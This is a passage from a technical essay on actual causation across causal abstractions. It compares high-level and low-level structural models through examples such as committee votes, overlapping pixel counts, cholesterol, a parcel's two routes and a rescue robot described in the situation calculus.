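τ(M_L(u, [Z_Y ← z′, Z_W ← z_W])) = M_H(τ_U(u), [Y ← y′, W ← w])

The effect φ is false in the state on the right, so the translated effect is false in the low-level model.

The block of Y, at its actual values, therefore passes AC1 and AC2 in the low-level model. It may still fail AC3, because a smaller part of the block may also pass AC2. If so, we can replace the block with that smaller part and repeat until no smaller part passes. This process ends because the block is finite, and it can't end with an empty set because holding variables at their actual values changes nothing by itself. So some non-empty part of Y's block is an actual cause of the translated effect.

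The argument only requires the two models to agree when nobody intervenes and when someone sets whole blocks, so it also covers a high-level model that drops a middle variable, such as the chain C → D → E without D. If C = 1 is a cause of E = 1 in the short model, it is also a cause of E = 1 in the long one.

Constructive abstraction suits this direction well. Xia and Bareinboim prove that, for the clusters they use, every high-level intervention has a low-level counterpart, but many low-level interventions have no high-level counterpart. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* distinguishes upward abstractions, which take specific low-level interventions to high-level ones, from downward abstractions, which take a high-level intervention whose value is still open, such as "set Y to something", to "set Y's block to something". The paper argues that constructive abstraction, which most authors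 present as upward, is more fundamentally downward. Many settings of the block may map to a specific value y′, and any of them will do in step 2 because they must all give the same high-level result.

### Three yes votes

Three committee members vote on a motion, which passes if at least two vote yes. The low-level model has a variable for each vote and one for the outcome. The high-level model replaces the votes with the number of yes votes, N, and the motion passes if N is at least 2. This is a constructive abstraction in which the three votes form the block for N. As in the election with 99 voters, setting a single vote has no high-level counterpart. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* describes such changes as only partial interventions on a high-level variable.

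Suppose all three vote yes. In the high-level model, N = 3 is a but-for cause of the motion passing, because the motion would have failed with N = 1. The literal translation of N = 3 is "all three members voted yes". In the low-level model, this satisfies AC2 but fails AC3, since changing any two votes is enough to defeat the motion. Changing only one vote leaves two in favour, even if the others are held at yes. So each pair of yes votes is an actual cause, but no single vote is, and nor is the set of all three.

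We cannot tell from the high-level model which part of the block is the cause. Suppose the third member always copies the first. The state map and the high-level model stay the same, and the total can still be anything from 0 to 3. The table shows what happens to the motion if we change some of the three yes votes to no.

| Votes changed to no | All members vote independently | Third member copies the first |
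|---|---|---|
| First | Passes | Fails |
| Second | Passes | Passes |
| Third | Passes | Passes |
| First and second | Fails | Fails |
| First and third | Fails | Fails |
| Second and third | Fails | Fails |

With a copying member, the first vote is a cause by itself, and the second and third votes together are another. Someone looking at the total sees the same cause, N = 3, in both cases. Minimality in the low-level model depends on what happens when someone changes part of a block, and the high-level model gives no information about those interventions.

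One high-level cause can correspond to many low-level causes. Halpern discusses an election that candidate A wins by 17 votes to 2. Under the two older Halpern–Pearl definitions, each of the 17 votes for A is a cause of the victory. Under the modified definition, each of the 24,310 sets of eight votes for A is a cause, because eight of A's voters would have to switch sides for A to lose, 10 to 9.

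The single votes count as causes again if "cause" also covers part of a cause. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) reports that Halpern suggested treating "cause" and "part of a cause" as synonyms under the modified definition. Each of the three committee members' votes is then a cause of the motion passing, whether or not the third member copies the first. By contrast, *What caused what?* (2017) allows an event at most one actual cause, the candidate with the greatest causal strength on a numerical measure. If symmetry gives several candidates the same greatest strength, the paper leaves undetermined which of them is the cause.

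If "cause" is read as "part of a cause," verdicts do not always carry over from the high-level model to the low-level one. When the high-level cause is a conjunction, the derivation applies to all its blocks taken together, and the part left after applying AC3 may include nothing from one of the blocks. In the bottle example, the conjunction of both throws is a cause in the three-variable model, but only Suzy's throw remains in the five-variable one.

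### A cause with no counterpart

The derivation depends on each high-level variable having a separate block of low-level variables. If two blocks share a variable, a high-level cause may have no low-level counterpart. A small version of Beckers and Halpern's pixel grid shows how this can happen.

An image has three pixels that can be on (1) or off (0): a at the top left, b at the top right and c at the bottom left. The low-level model has a variable for each. The high-level model has two counts, UH = a + b for the upper half and LH = a + c for the left half, which share pixel a. In both models, a sensor reading E is 1 if UH ≥ 1 or LH ≤ 1, and otherwise 0. The outside factors determine the pixels and hence the two counts. The high-level equation gives these values of E:

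| | LH = 0 | LH = 1 | LH = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UH = 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 (impossible pair) |
| UH = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| UH = 2 | 1 (impossible pair) | 1 | 1 |

Suppose all three pixels are on, so that UH = 2, LH = 2 and E = 1. If we hold LH at 2 and set UH to 0 in the high-level model, E becomes 0, so UH = 2 is an actual cause of E = 1.

The low-level model contains no such cause. E is 0 only if the upper half is completely off and the left half is completely on, which is impossible because pixel a belongs to both. E is therefore 1 for all eight settings of the pixels. No change to the pixels makes it 0, whatever the witness, so the only cause of E = 1 is, trivially, E = 1 itself.

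The two models nevertheless agree on every intervention that sets all three pixels, and on doing nothing. The problem is that the test used an intervention outside this allowed set. The value of E at UH = 0 and LH = 2 corresponds to nothing in the low-level model, so it is arbitrary. Changing it from 0 to 1 would not affect any prediction about an allowed intervention, but UH = 2 would no longer be a cause.

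This mistake is easy to make because a search for a witness may use any intervention in the model, while a τ-abstraction guarantees agreement between the two models only for the allowed interventions.

In Beckers and Halpern's example, the grid has 100 × 100 pixels and each count can be as high as 5,000. The halves share 2,500 pixels, so the two counts can differ by at most 2,500. To keep impossible pairs of counts out of every context, Beckers and Halpern let a single outside factor determine both counts and give it only possible pairs as values. They also allow only interventions that set both counts at once to a possible pair.

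It is less clear whether the impossible pairs still count as states. If they do, τ is not surjective, though the definition of a τ-abstraction requires it to be. If they don't, switching off a and b in the three-pixel image leaves LH free to be 0 or 1, which are now the only values compatible with UH = 0, so the derived map pairs this intervention with "set UH to 0". But when all pixels start on, switching off a and b gives LH = 1, while setting UH to 0 in the high-level model leaves LH at 2. On either reading, "set UH to 0" has to stay outside the allowed set.

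Beckers and Halpern also mention that replacing the two counts with a single count of the black pixels across both halves avoids the overlap. The result is a strong abstraction. In the small image, this removes the false cause, but it also removes any way to ask about the upper half separately.

### Models that include the constraint

Another approach is to put both sets of variables in one model and state how they are related. In *Causal Models with Constraints*, Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock (2023) extend structural causal models to include non-causal relations between variables, such as those between weight in pounds and weight in kilograms, or between total cholesterol and its components. An abstraction can be treated the same way, with the state map τ as the constraint. An intervention that violates the constraint has no solution, and Beckers and colleagues suggest viewing disallowed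 interventions as ones without solutions.

In one of their examples, a patient suffers heatstroke if the temperature reaches 40 degrees Celsius. The actual temperature is 35 degrees, or 95 Fahrenheit. If we set the Fahrenheit variable to 104 and leave the equation for Celsius in place, Celsius stays at 35 and the constraint between the two scales fails. The model then has no solution, so every statement about what would happen is vacuously true, including both "the patient would get heatstroke" and "the patient would not".

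This convention can produce false verdicts about actual causation. AC2 requires the effect to be false under some intervention, and under an intervention without solutions every effect is vacuously false. Setting Fahrenheit to 104 has no solutions, so the temperature in Fahrenheit would count as a cause of anything that happened, related to it or not. If we apply the modified definition to such models, AC2 must also require that the intervention has at least one solution.

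Beckers and colleagues also introduce an operation called disconnection, which removes a variable's equation so that the constraints determine its value. If we disconnect Celsius and set Fahrenheit to 104, Celsius becomes 40 and the patient gets heatstroke. In the pixel example, we can let the constraints alone determine UH and LH. If we then set UH to 0 and disconnect a and b, both pixels turn off. Pixel c stays on, LH falls to 1 and E remains 1. So UH = 2 did not cause E = 1 in the combined model, just as in the low-level model.

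Disconnection requires us to decide what to disconnect. Suppose we want to raise a patient's total cholesterol. If we disconnect only low-density cholesterol (LDL) or only high-density cholesterol (HDL), that component has to supply the whole increase. If we disconnect all the components, any mixture that adds up to the new total is a solution.

### One high-level change, several low-level versions

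The high-level intervention in the pixel example has no low-level version, whereas an intervention on total cholesterol has several, with different effects. Spirtes and Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, call such an intervention ambiguous and give a numerical example with invented probabilities. In their example, LDL and HDL can each be low or high, and total cholesterol is low if both are low, high if both are high, and medium otherwise.

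| HDL | LDL | Total | Probability of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 |

Setting total cholesterol to medium leads to a risk of 0.1 or 0.8, depending on the HDL and LDL levels used to reach it. In the example, 20 percent of people have high HDL and, independently, 40 percent have high LDL, which makes the overall risk about 0.48. The same intervention on the total can therefore raise or lower the risk. Among people whose total is medium without any intervention, the risk is about 0.61, which differs from the risk under either version of the intervention.

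Spirtes and Scheines consider four ways to answer the question of what setting the total to medium would do: reporting both risks, putting probabilities on the underlying levels, saying that one can't tell, or reporting a single risk as if it were the only one. They call the last misleading. A randomized trial would produce that misleading answer, because its results would not show that they depended on the particular drug or diet.

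*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) reaches an even more negative conclusion about a similar example. Under one of its interpretations of an intervention, a model in which total cholesterol affects heart disease and a model in which heart disease affects total cholesterol are both invalid, even though the two variables are correlated.

This affects actual causation too, as a deterministic case shows. Suppose that people get heart disease exactly when their LDL is high and their HDL is low. A patient with high levels of both stays healthy. In the low-level model, the high HDL is a but-for cause of the patient's health, and the high LDL isn't a cause at all. In the high-level model, we ask whether the high total cholesterol was a cause. Lowering it to medium by cutting HDL would have made the patient ill, but cutting LDL instead would not.

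No high-level equation can represent both results. If the equation gives "ill" for a medium total, the high total is a cause. If it gives "healthy", the high total isn't a cause, because a low total also leaves the patient healthy. We could instead check the low-level versions of the change, but then we need a rule for combining their results. The high total is a cause if the rule requires only some version to remove the effect, but not if it requires every version to. Under a constructive abstraction the two rules always agree, because all versions of a high-level change have the same high-level result.

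An example from Halpern and Pass has the same structure. Bob is in a room with a ticking bomb, which he could defuse by entering a secret 100-digit code. He runs away and the bomb explodes. The modified definition allows any alternative value of the candidate cause, including the one correct code, so running away was a cause of the explosion. Halpern and Pass find this less reasonable than asking which code Bob would have entered if he had stayed. Running away was then a cause if he knew the code, and probably wasn't if he didn't. They add that the modified definition's verdict seems right when the code has only one digit.

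For the patient, the corresponding question is how a lower total would have come about. The answer may depend on the patient's diet or on what a doctor would have prescribed. A high-level model that contains only the total and the disease cannot represent this information.

Ambiguity depends on the effect as well as the intervention. In a variant of their example, Spirtes and Scheines let the risk of heart disease depend only on total cholesterol: 0.1 if it is low, 0.3 if medium and 0.8 if high. Both ways of reaching a medium total then give a risk of 0.3, so the effect on heart disease is determinate. But the risk of another disease in the example depends on HDL alone, and is 0.2 if HDL is low and 0.9 if it is high, so the effect of the total on that disease is still ambiguous. The person and the robot may therefore be able to use a concept safely for one requirement but not for another.

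### Admitting only tests with a counterpart

An obvious fix for the pixel example is to reject any test that has no low-level counterpart. Halpern and Pass's general definition allows such a rule because it takes the set of admissible witnesses, C, as a parameter. An event A is a cause of B relative to C if both happened and C contains a true statement such that B would have been false if A had been false and the statement had remained true. A must also be minimal. Halpern and Pass prove that, in causal models, this definition gives the same verdicts as the modified Halpern–Pearl definition if C consists of all statements of the form "these variables have these values".

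To remove the false cause among the pixels, we have to restrict the contrast value as well as the witnesses. Setting UH to 0 in the high-level model leaves LH at 2 even if we don't hold it there, because neither count appears in the other's equation, so the test succeeds with an empty witness. Another of Halpern and Pass's theorems suggests how to add the restriction. To recover the modified definition in structures made up of possible states, they add statements of the form "X has its actual value or the value x′", which specify the contrast. We can therefore let C contain only statements that specify both a contrast and a witness, and admit a statement only if the combined intervention is the counterpart of an allowed low-level one.

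Under this rule, neither count is a cause in the pixel model, which is the right answer. The admissible tests set the two counts to possible pairs, and E is 1 for every possible pair. Structures made up of possible states also need the rule. If no state has UH = 0 and LH = 2, a counterfactual about that pair is vacuously true, just as in a model with constraints. Without a restriction on C, UH = 2 would again count as a cause of everything that happened.

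The rule also guarantees that every high-level cause has some low-level cause behind it, even without separate blocks. If an admissible high-level test makes the effect false, then by the rule some allowed low-level intervention makes the translated effect false. Any variables that this intervention sets to the values they already have can serve as the witness. The variables it changes then pass AC2 together, so at least one non-empty subset of them is an actual cause.

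But the low-level cause may be somewhere unexpected. We can adapt another of Beckers and Halpern's examples, in which two lamps each have their own switch and a master switch lights both. The low-level variables are the three switches, and the high-level variables are whether each lamp is lit. The allowed interventions set all three switches. An alarm sounds only if lamp 1 is dark while lamp 2 is lit. In the actual situation, the master switch is on and the other two are off, so both lamps are lit and the alarm is silent.

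In the high-level model, lamp 1 being lit is a cause of the silence, because the alarm sounds if we darken lamp 1 and hold lamp 2 lit. This test is admissible because we can turn off the master switch and turn on lamp 2's own switch. Neither change sets off the alarm by itself, so the low-level cause of the silence is a conjunction: the master switch was on and lamp 2's own switch was off. But lamp 2's own switch doesn't affect whether lamp 1 is lit. With separate blocks, we can hold the witness's low-level variables at their actual values, which keeps the low-level cause inside the block for the high-level cause. Here the lamps share the master switch, so keeping lamp 2 lit requires changing its own switch.

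The same example shows why it is not enough for a high-level intervention to have a counterpart under the derived map. Every high-level intervention on the lamps has one. The counterpart of "darken lamp 1" turns off both lamp 1's switch and the master switch. In the present context this also darkens lamp 2, which stays lit in the high-level model. The rule must therefore require that the two models give matching results for the intervention, which is the purpose of the allowed set.

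Researchers have also proposed limiting the tests for other reasons. In one of Halpern's examples, an engineer flips a switch and sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left, and the two tracks meet again before the station. If we undo the flip but hold fixed that the train did not take the left track, the train takes neither track and never arrives, so the flip counts as a cause of its arrival. Halpern discounts this test because a train that avoids the left track when the switch points left is less normal than what actually happened. Halpern and Pass are exploring whether a suitable choice of C can capture normality.

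Requiring a test to have a low-level counterpart is more permissive than requiring it to be normal. In the test that identifies Suzy's throw as a cause, Billy's accurate rock fails to hit an intact bottle. This is abnormal, but a low-level model that tracks the rock's path could produce it by deflecting the rock, so the test would remain admissible if the allowed set included that deflection. The test on UH would be inadmissible because nothing can turn pixel a on and off at once.

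Removing tests can add causes as well as remove them. If we exclude every witness that includes SH or BH from the five-variable model of the bottle, the two throws get the same verdict as in the three-variable model, so Billy's throw becomes part of a cause, which it is not when all witnesses are allowed. Whoever writes "do not cause the break" would therefore have to choose the allowed interventions as well as the variables. Some philosophers would object that a high-level cause needs no low-level match.

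## Low-level causes that the high-level model does not show

A constructive abstraction guarantees that every high-level cause has an underlying low-level cause. But an event can be an actual cause in the low-level model even when its exact counterpart is not a cause in the high-level model.

### A parcel with two routes

A depot sends a parcel by the north road (C = 1) or the south road (C = 0). N is 1 if the parcel travels along the north road, and S is 1 if it takes the south road, so N = C and S = 1 − C. The parcel arrives (E = 1) when N + S ≥ 1. The high-level model keeps C and E but replaces N and S with the count T = N + S. T is 1 whichever road the depot chooses, so the high-level equation for T is T = 1, and E is 1 when T ≥ 1.

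This is a constructive abstraction. The blocks are {C}, {N, S} and {E}, and each determines one high-level variable. Some setting of N and S produces each possible count (0, 1 or 2), so every high-level intervention has a low-level counterpart.

We also have to check that the models agree wherever the derived map ω_τ is defined. If we set only N to 0, the count can still be 0 or 1 but not 2. If we set only N to 1, the count can be 1 or 2 but not 0. No high-level intervention allows exactly those values, so ω_τ is undefined in both cases, and the same is true for S. The remaining interventions set both N and S or neither. If we set neither, T is 1 in both models, whatever we do to C. If we set both, T is their sum in both models. E follows from T by the same rule in both models, unless we set E directly.

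Suppose the parcel goes north, so C = 1, N = 1, S = 0 and E = 1. The table shows what happens when we change the route.

| Model | Intervention | Count T | Parcel arrives? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-level | Set C to 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Low-level | Set C to 0, hold S at 0 | 0 | No |
| High-level | Set C to 0 | 1 | Yes |
| High-level | Set C to 0, hold T at 1 | 1 | Yes |

In the low-level model, C = 1 is an actual cause of the delivery, with S as the witness. In the high-level model, it is neither a cause nor part of one. Any set of events that includes it and satisfies AC2 must also include T = 1 or the delivery itself, and each of those satisfies AC2 alone, so the set is not minimal.

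### Witnesses that split a block

The successful low-level test holds S fixed while N responds to the change in C. S and N belong to the same block, so the test fixes only one of the two variables that the count describes, which no high-level intervention does.

We can still translate the test if we complete it first. When we set C to 0 and hold S at 0, N becomes 0. Setting a variable to the value it would take anyway changes nothing, so we can add "set N to 0" to the intervention. The intervention then covers the whole block, and its high-level counterpart is "set C to 0 and T to 0". The parcel fails to arrive in both models. But T was actually 1, so setting it to 0 changes it rather than holding it fixed as a witness. Changing T alone would have stopped the delivery, so the high-level cause is T = 1, the fact that the parcel was on exactly one road.

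The same steps work for any constructive abstraction. If a low-level test makes the translated effect false, completing every block it touches gives a test whose high-level counterpart makes the high-level effect false. The high-level variables that this counterpart changes therefore pass AC2 together, and at least one non-empty subset of them is an actual cause. So an effect that the high-level model can express never loses all its causes. However, the high-level cause may come from the witness's block, as it does here, rather than the candidate's.

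It also follows that a low-level cause carries over to the high-level model if the candidate lies within one block and, in the completed test, the blocks of all the other witness variables keep their actual high-level values. The candidate's own high-level variable is then the only one that changes, so it is a cause. N = 1 meets this condition because setting N to 0 stops the delivery without any witness, and the corresponding high-level event, T = 1, is also a cause.

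### "North or south" instead of the count

The parcel arrives whether T is 1 or 2, so the count may seem more detailed than necessary. We can replace it with a variable O that is 1 if the parcel is on the north road or the south road, and 0 otherwise. The high-level equations become O = 1 and E = O, and the choice of route is still not a cause of the delivery.

This time the map is not a strong abstraction. If we set N to 0, O can still be 0 or 1, depending on S, so ω_τ pairs this intervention with doing nothing. But when the depot has chosen the north route, setting N to 0 stops a delivery that would otherwise arrive. Changing the high-level equations would not help, because the same high-level intervention would have to give two different results in the same context. The test that made the choice of route a cause now has a high-level counterpart as well. The derived map pairs "set C to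 0 and hold S at 0" with "set C to 0", and the two models give different results for whether the parcel arrives.

Beckers and Halpern found the same failure in the example that the two lamps with a master switch are based on. Suppose that the lamps' own switches are off with probabilities a and b, and the master switch with probability c, all independently. Both lamps are dark with probability abc if nobody intervenes, and with probability ab if someone turns the master switch off. Yet ω_τ maps turning it off to doing nothing. Their repair allows only interventions that turn the master switch off, which rules out even the empty intervention. The parcel needs a milder restriction, allowing only interventions that set both N and S or neither. With that restriction, "north or south" gives a τ-abstraction that covers every high-level intervention.

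So the two coarsenings give the same verdict on the choice of route, but only the count passes the test for strong abstraction. The only difference is that the count has a separate value for a parcel on both roads at once. Halpern and Pearl, discussing a train that can take either of two tracks, think it reasonable to disallow settings that put it on both. If we exclude that setting for the parcel, the count can only be 0 or 1, and it fails the test too. Whether the formal test exposes the problem therefore depends on including a value that never occurs and would make no difference to the delivery if it did.

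Merging the values 1 and 2 of the count turns the count model into the "north or south" model. This step is a constructive abstraction, so two constructive abstractions in a row here give a map that isn't even strong. Beckers and Halpern prove that uniform transformations can be chained, but the parcel example shows that chaining strong abstractions does not always give a strong abstraction. After the merger, ω_τ is defined for interventions where it was previously undefined, so the models must match under more interventions.

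Weaker conditions do not distinguish the two coarsenings. For example, *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* states an "abstract invariance condition", which requires the equations to give the same high-level values when applied to any two low-level states with the same high-level description. Both the count and "north or south" satisfy it. The stricter definition is still used. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), for example, applies it to neural networks, with separate sets of neurons as the blocks.

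### Did the choice of route cause the delivery?

The high-level model is not obviously wrong. The parcel example has the same structure as one in which an engineer sends a train down one of two tracks that later rejoin. Halpern and Pearl quote a version of the train example that says the switch is not a cause of the arrival and "merely helps to determine how the arrival is brought about". *Enablers and Inhibitors in Causal Justifications of Logic Programs* (2016) reports that the philosopher Ned Hall argued the opposite in 2000, on the grounds that the switch contributed to the train taking the track it did.

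Halpern and Pearl's own answer depends on the variables. Flipping the switch is not a cause of the arrival if the model has one variable for the track, but it is a cause if each track has its own variable. They ask whether a change in representation can turn a non-cause into a cause, and answer, "It can and it should!" In their view, two variables describe two independent mechanisms, either of which could fail while the other worked. *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014) makes the general point that adding a variable to a model commits us to being able to intervene on it. By this standard, anyone who includes S must take seriously the possibility that the depot sends a parcel south but the parcel never gets onto the south road.

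In fact, the south road was open. If a landslide had blocked it, the low-level equation for S would give 0 whatever the depot did, and the count would be 1 if the parcel went north and 0 if it went south. Choosing the north route would then be a but-for cause of the delivery in both models. In the model that uses the count, the choice of route is therefore a cause if the other road would have failed, but not if it would have worked. That seems to be what most people mean when they ask whether the choice mattered.

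The low-level verdict also depends on which details the model includes. Halpern considers a version of the railway story whose variables record whether each track is blocked instead of where the train went. Both tracks are clear, and if they are held clear, the train arrives whichever way the switch points, so flipping the switch is not a cause under the modified definition. A low-level model of the parcel with variables for blocked roads gives the same result. The cause missing from the count model is therefore also missing from some detailed models of the delivery.

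Adding options can also change the verdict. *Embracing Background Knowledge in the Analysis of Actual Causality* (2023) criticizes the usual treatments of the railway story for needing a new model, or giving completely different answers, when a neutral switch position or a third route that doesn't rejoin the others is added. If the depot could also have sent the parcel down a dead end, choosing north becomes a but-for cause of the delivery in both the low-level model and the count model, even if nobody considered the dead end.

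The bottle example makes it harder to defend the high-level model in general. Merging SH and BH in the five-variable model into a count of the rocks that hit the intact bottle again gives a constructive abstraction, by the same check as for the parcel. In the high-level model the count is 1 if either child throws, so Suzy's throw is no longer a cause on its own, and Billy's throw becomes part of a cause. The witness for Suzy's throw was BH, which can no longer be held fixed separately because it has been merged with SH.

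Nearly everyone would call this an error, yet the two cases have almost the same equations. If we take Billy's throw as given, the five-variable model reduces to SH = ST and BH = 1 − SH, with the bottle shattering when SH + BH ≥ 1. The only difference from the parcel model is that BH depends on Suzy's hit rather than directly on her throw. Admitting only normal tests would not obviously help, since the test for Suzy's throw is as abnormal as the one for the parcel. People may judge the cases differently because they see two rocks as separate threats to the bottle but two roads as ways of making the same delivery. Neither model contains that information. The choice of model matters for a prohibition, because an agent told not to cause the delivery could break the rule according to one model of the delivery and obey it according to the other.

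### Doses of aspirin

A high-level model can also lose causes by merging different values of a single variable, as when Ibeling and Icard merge four doses of aspirin, from 300 to 600 milligrams, into "took aspirin". Their condition for a harmless merger, that all the doses have the same effect on a given person, is the second half of what statisticians call the stable unit treatment value assumption. (The first half says that one person's treatment doesn't affect another person's outcome.)

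The condition must hold for each person, not just on average. If 300 milligrams would cure only Ann's headache and 600 milligrams only Ben's, the two doses have the same success rate, but the effect of "took aspirin" on each of them depends on the dose.

When the condition holds, merging the doses loses no cause of an outcome that the high-level model can express. Suppose a patient took 600 milligrams and the headache went away. It would also have gone away with 300 milligrams, so if the dose was a cause, the alternative that shows this must be taking no aspirin, which the high-level model includes. For this argument to work, the doses must also be equivalent when we hold other variables fixed, since a witness may involve doing so.

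The low-level model can also show causes of effects that are too fine for the high-level model to represent. Suppose that 500 or 600 milligrams would relieve this patient's headache within half an hour, while 300 or 400 would take an hour. The high-level model records only whether the headache went away, so all four doses have the same high-level outcome and the condition holds. The abstract invariance condition also allows this, because it compares outcomes only after the state map has coarsened them. In the low-level model, the 600-milligram dose was a cause of the quick relief, since 300 milligrams would have been slower. The high-level model has no event for quick relief, so we cannot ask in that model what caused it. If we add the speed of relief to the high-level model, the condition fails and we have to separate the doses again.

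In this case people usually intend the loss. Someone who says that aspirin cured a headache is comparing taking it with not taking it, and would be surprised to hear that the dose mattered. But if only the larger doses cause bleeding, "took aspirin" is too coarse for a doctor who wants to know why the patient's stomach bled.

*Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* deals with mergers that break the condition. Its example has two cheap insurance plans and one expensive plan. An insurer approves claims with probability 0.9 under the first cheap plan and the expensive plan, but 0.1 under the second cheap plan. Merging the cheap plans therefore leaves it unclear what "choose a cheap plan" would do. The paper's solution, a projected abstraction, treats this intervention as a random choice between the two cheap plans and moves the lost detail into the outside factors.

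This solution allows useful predictions, but it can remove an actual cause of an outcome that both models describe. Suppose an insurer refuses a claim from a customer with the second cheap plan, and would have approved it under the first cheap plan but refused it under the expensive plan. In the low-level model, having the second cheap plan is a but-for cause of the refusal. In the high-level model, which cheap plan the customer had is part of the context, so no intervention can change it. The only alternative to a cheap plan is an expensive one, and the insurer refuses the claim either way, so having a cheap plan is not a cause.

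"No" is the right answer if the customer is asking whether paying less led to the refusal, because paying more would not have helped. But if the complaint is against a broker who recommended the second plan over the first, the high-level model leaves out the relevant difference between the two plans.

### General patterns and particular causes

A general model may have to leave out such causes to be useful. Gebharter and Hüttemann (2023), in *Causal Bayes Nets and Token-Causation*, argue that general causal structure is robust because it omits details that particular causes depend on. A causal Bayes net consists of a graph, whose arrows show which variables directly affect which, and a probability distribution. To build a net from particular causes, they first look for pairs of variables where some value of one causes some value of the other in at least one physically possible case. They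 then use the frequencies of different outcomes across cases to separate direct causes from indirect ones.

They try this with three theories of particular causation. One relies on chains of but-for dependence, one on physical processes that carry quantities such as energy, and one on whether an event disrupts what a system would otherwise have done. When Suzy's rock reaches a vase before Billy's, neither throw is a cause under the first theory, and only Suzy's is under the other two. But under all three, Billy's throw is a cause when he throws alone. One such case is enough for an arrow, so all three theories give the same graph, with an arrow from each throw to the vase breaking. But in their other example, where a fighter pilot shoots down an enemy who would have stopped a bombing raid, some of the arrows depend on the theory.

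The graph is much less informative about a particular vase. Suzy's rock may arrive first, Billy's may, or they may arrive together. In all three cases the vase breaks if at least one child throws, so the arrows and the equation are the same. Gebharter and Hüttemann apply the philosopher James Woodward's definition of actual cause, which counts both throws as causes in every case. No other definition could tell the cases apart using only this graph and equation. Gebharter and Hüttemann accept that extra variables might help, but point out that these would have to supply exactly the details that don't matter for the general pattern.

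The five-variable model of the bottle does include them, and the modified definition then gives the accepted verdict. The argument therefore works better as a warning about where to apply definitions of actual cause than as an objection to them. A model used to determine who broke a particular vase must include whose rock arrived first, though it can omit this detail if the question is only whether throwing rocks breaks vases.

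The parcel example shows that even the general pattern is not always independent of the verdicts on particular cases. Gebharter and Hüttemann's method assumes that direct causes in particular cases also appear as statistical dependence across cases. If a graph contains only the choice of route and the delivery, and both roads are always open, every parcel arrives. The two variables are then independent, so the method draws no arrow between them. The graph is wrong if the choice of route caused this delivery, as it did in the low-level model, but right if the choice only determined how the parcel got there.

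## Actions and programs as causes at two levels of detail

People often describe what happened as a list of actions, for example that a robot updated its software, drove to the site and cleared the rubble. Structural causal models have no built-in way to represent actions or their order. *From Actions to Programs as Abstract Actual Causes* (Banihashemi, Khan and Soutchanski, 2022) uses a language that represents both, and proves theorems about when a cause in a short list of high-level actions is also a cause in a more detailed list, and vice versa.

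### Causes in a history of actions

The language here is the situation calculus, a logic for describing how actions change the world. A situation is the history of actions performed since the start. A fluent is a condition that actions can change, such as whether a door is open. A theory of a domain specifies when each action is possible and which actions make each fluent true or false. It also describes the initial situation, perhaps incompletely.

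In *Situation Calculus Semantics for Actual Causality*, Batusov and Soutchanski (2018) defined causes for such histories. The direct cause of an effect is the action that made it true for good, meaning that the effect was false just before the action and true from then until the end of the history. To find indirect causes, we go back to the moment before that action and ask what had to hold for the action to be possible and to have its effect. The action that made this condition true for good is also a cause. We repeat this step until no earlier action qualifies. Batusov and Soutchanski call all these actions achievement causes.

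*Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Actual Root Causes* (Khan and Soutchanski, 2020) illustrates the idea with a car that two hackers can attack. The first can break in over the air if the car's software lacks a security patch, and the second can copy the key signal if the car is at the same intersection as the hacker. In the example, the first hacker takes over the car, someone recovers it and installs the patch, and the driver then goes to the second hacker's intersection. The second hacker takes over the car and erases the patch, and the first hacker attacks again.

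The car ends up hacked, and the causes are the drive and the second hacker's attack. The first attack is not a cause because its effect did not last, and the final attack is not a cause because the car was already hacked by then. The drive is an indirect cause because the key signal was out of reach until the car was driven.

Later work keeps this notion of a direct cause. *Reasoning about Actual Causes in Nondeterministic Domains* (2024) applies it to actions with uncertain outcomes, and *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (2026) applies it to systems that also change continuously.

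### Differences from Halpern–Pearl causes

Whether an event is an achievement cause depends on the order of events. In the forest fire example where either the match or the lightning is enough, if the match falls first, it is a cause and the lightning is not. The three-variable model does not represent this order, so the modified Halpern–Pearl definition cannot distinguish the match from the lightning in that model.

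Batusov and Soutchanski connect the two definitions by translating a structural causal model into the situation calculus. In the translation, actions compute the variables one at a time, in any order the equations permit. They prove that an event is a Halpern–Pearl cause on its own exactly when computing its value is an achievement cause of the effect in every order. It is part of a cause exactly when this holds in at least one order. The forest fire example has four orders, and the match is an achievement cause in two of them, so it is only part of a cause.

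The definitions also differ on the railway switch. We work backwards from the train's arrival to its passing the second junction, and then the first. Just before the first junction, arriving required that the train would take either the left or the right track. That was true whichever way the switch pointed, so the search stops and flipping the switch is not a cause.

Batusov and Soutchanski write that the modified Halpern–Pearl definition agrees that the flip is not a cause, even in a model with a separate variable for each track. This appears to be a mistake. Their equations are the same as the parcel example's, with the variables renamed, and holding the unused track empty makes the flip a cause, just as holding S at 0 made the choice of road a cause. Their theorem gives the same result, because in every permitted order the switch has to be computed before the train's arrival can be determined.

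In *A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus* (Liu and Belle, 2025), a robot picks up object C and then object D, and the effect is that it holds at least one of them. Picking up C is the only achievement cause. Liu and Belle propose a definition based on removing actions from the history, which makes the two pickups together the cause, as in a simple Halpern–Pearl model. Adding variables that record which pickup achieved the effect, like those that record whose rock hit the bottle, would single out the first pickup, but they object that this comes close to writing the answer into the model.

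Achievement causes are always actions that occurred, so a robot's failure to steady a wobbling vase can't be one, although "did not steady the vase" can be a cause in a structural causal model. An effect that was true from the start also has no achievement cause. Batusov and Soutchanski use a separate notion, the maintenance cause, for actions that protect an existing state of affairs from a threat. The theorems below have the same limits, so they cover actions that brought about a breakage but not failures to prevent one.

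### From high-level actions to low-level programs

*From Actions to Programs as Abstract Actual Causes* uses the running example of a rescue robot, Rob, which starts at its station and has to help at location L1. In the low-level theory, Rob can update its software, drive to a location, remove rubble or evacuate people, but it must be at a location to do either of the last two there.

Suppose Rob updates its software, drives to L1 and removes the rubble there. Removing the rubble makes it true that some location is clear, so it is the direct cause of that effect. The removal was possible only because Rob was at L1, so the drive is an indirect cause. The software update did neither, so it isn't a cause.

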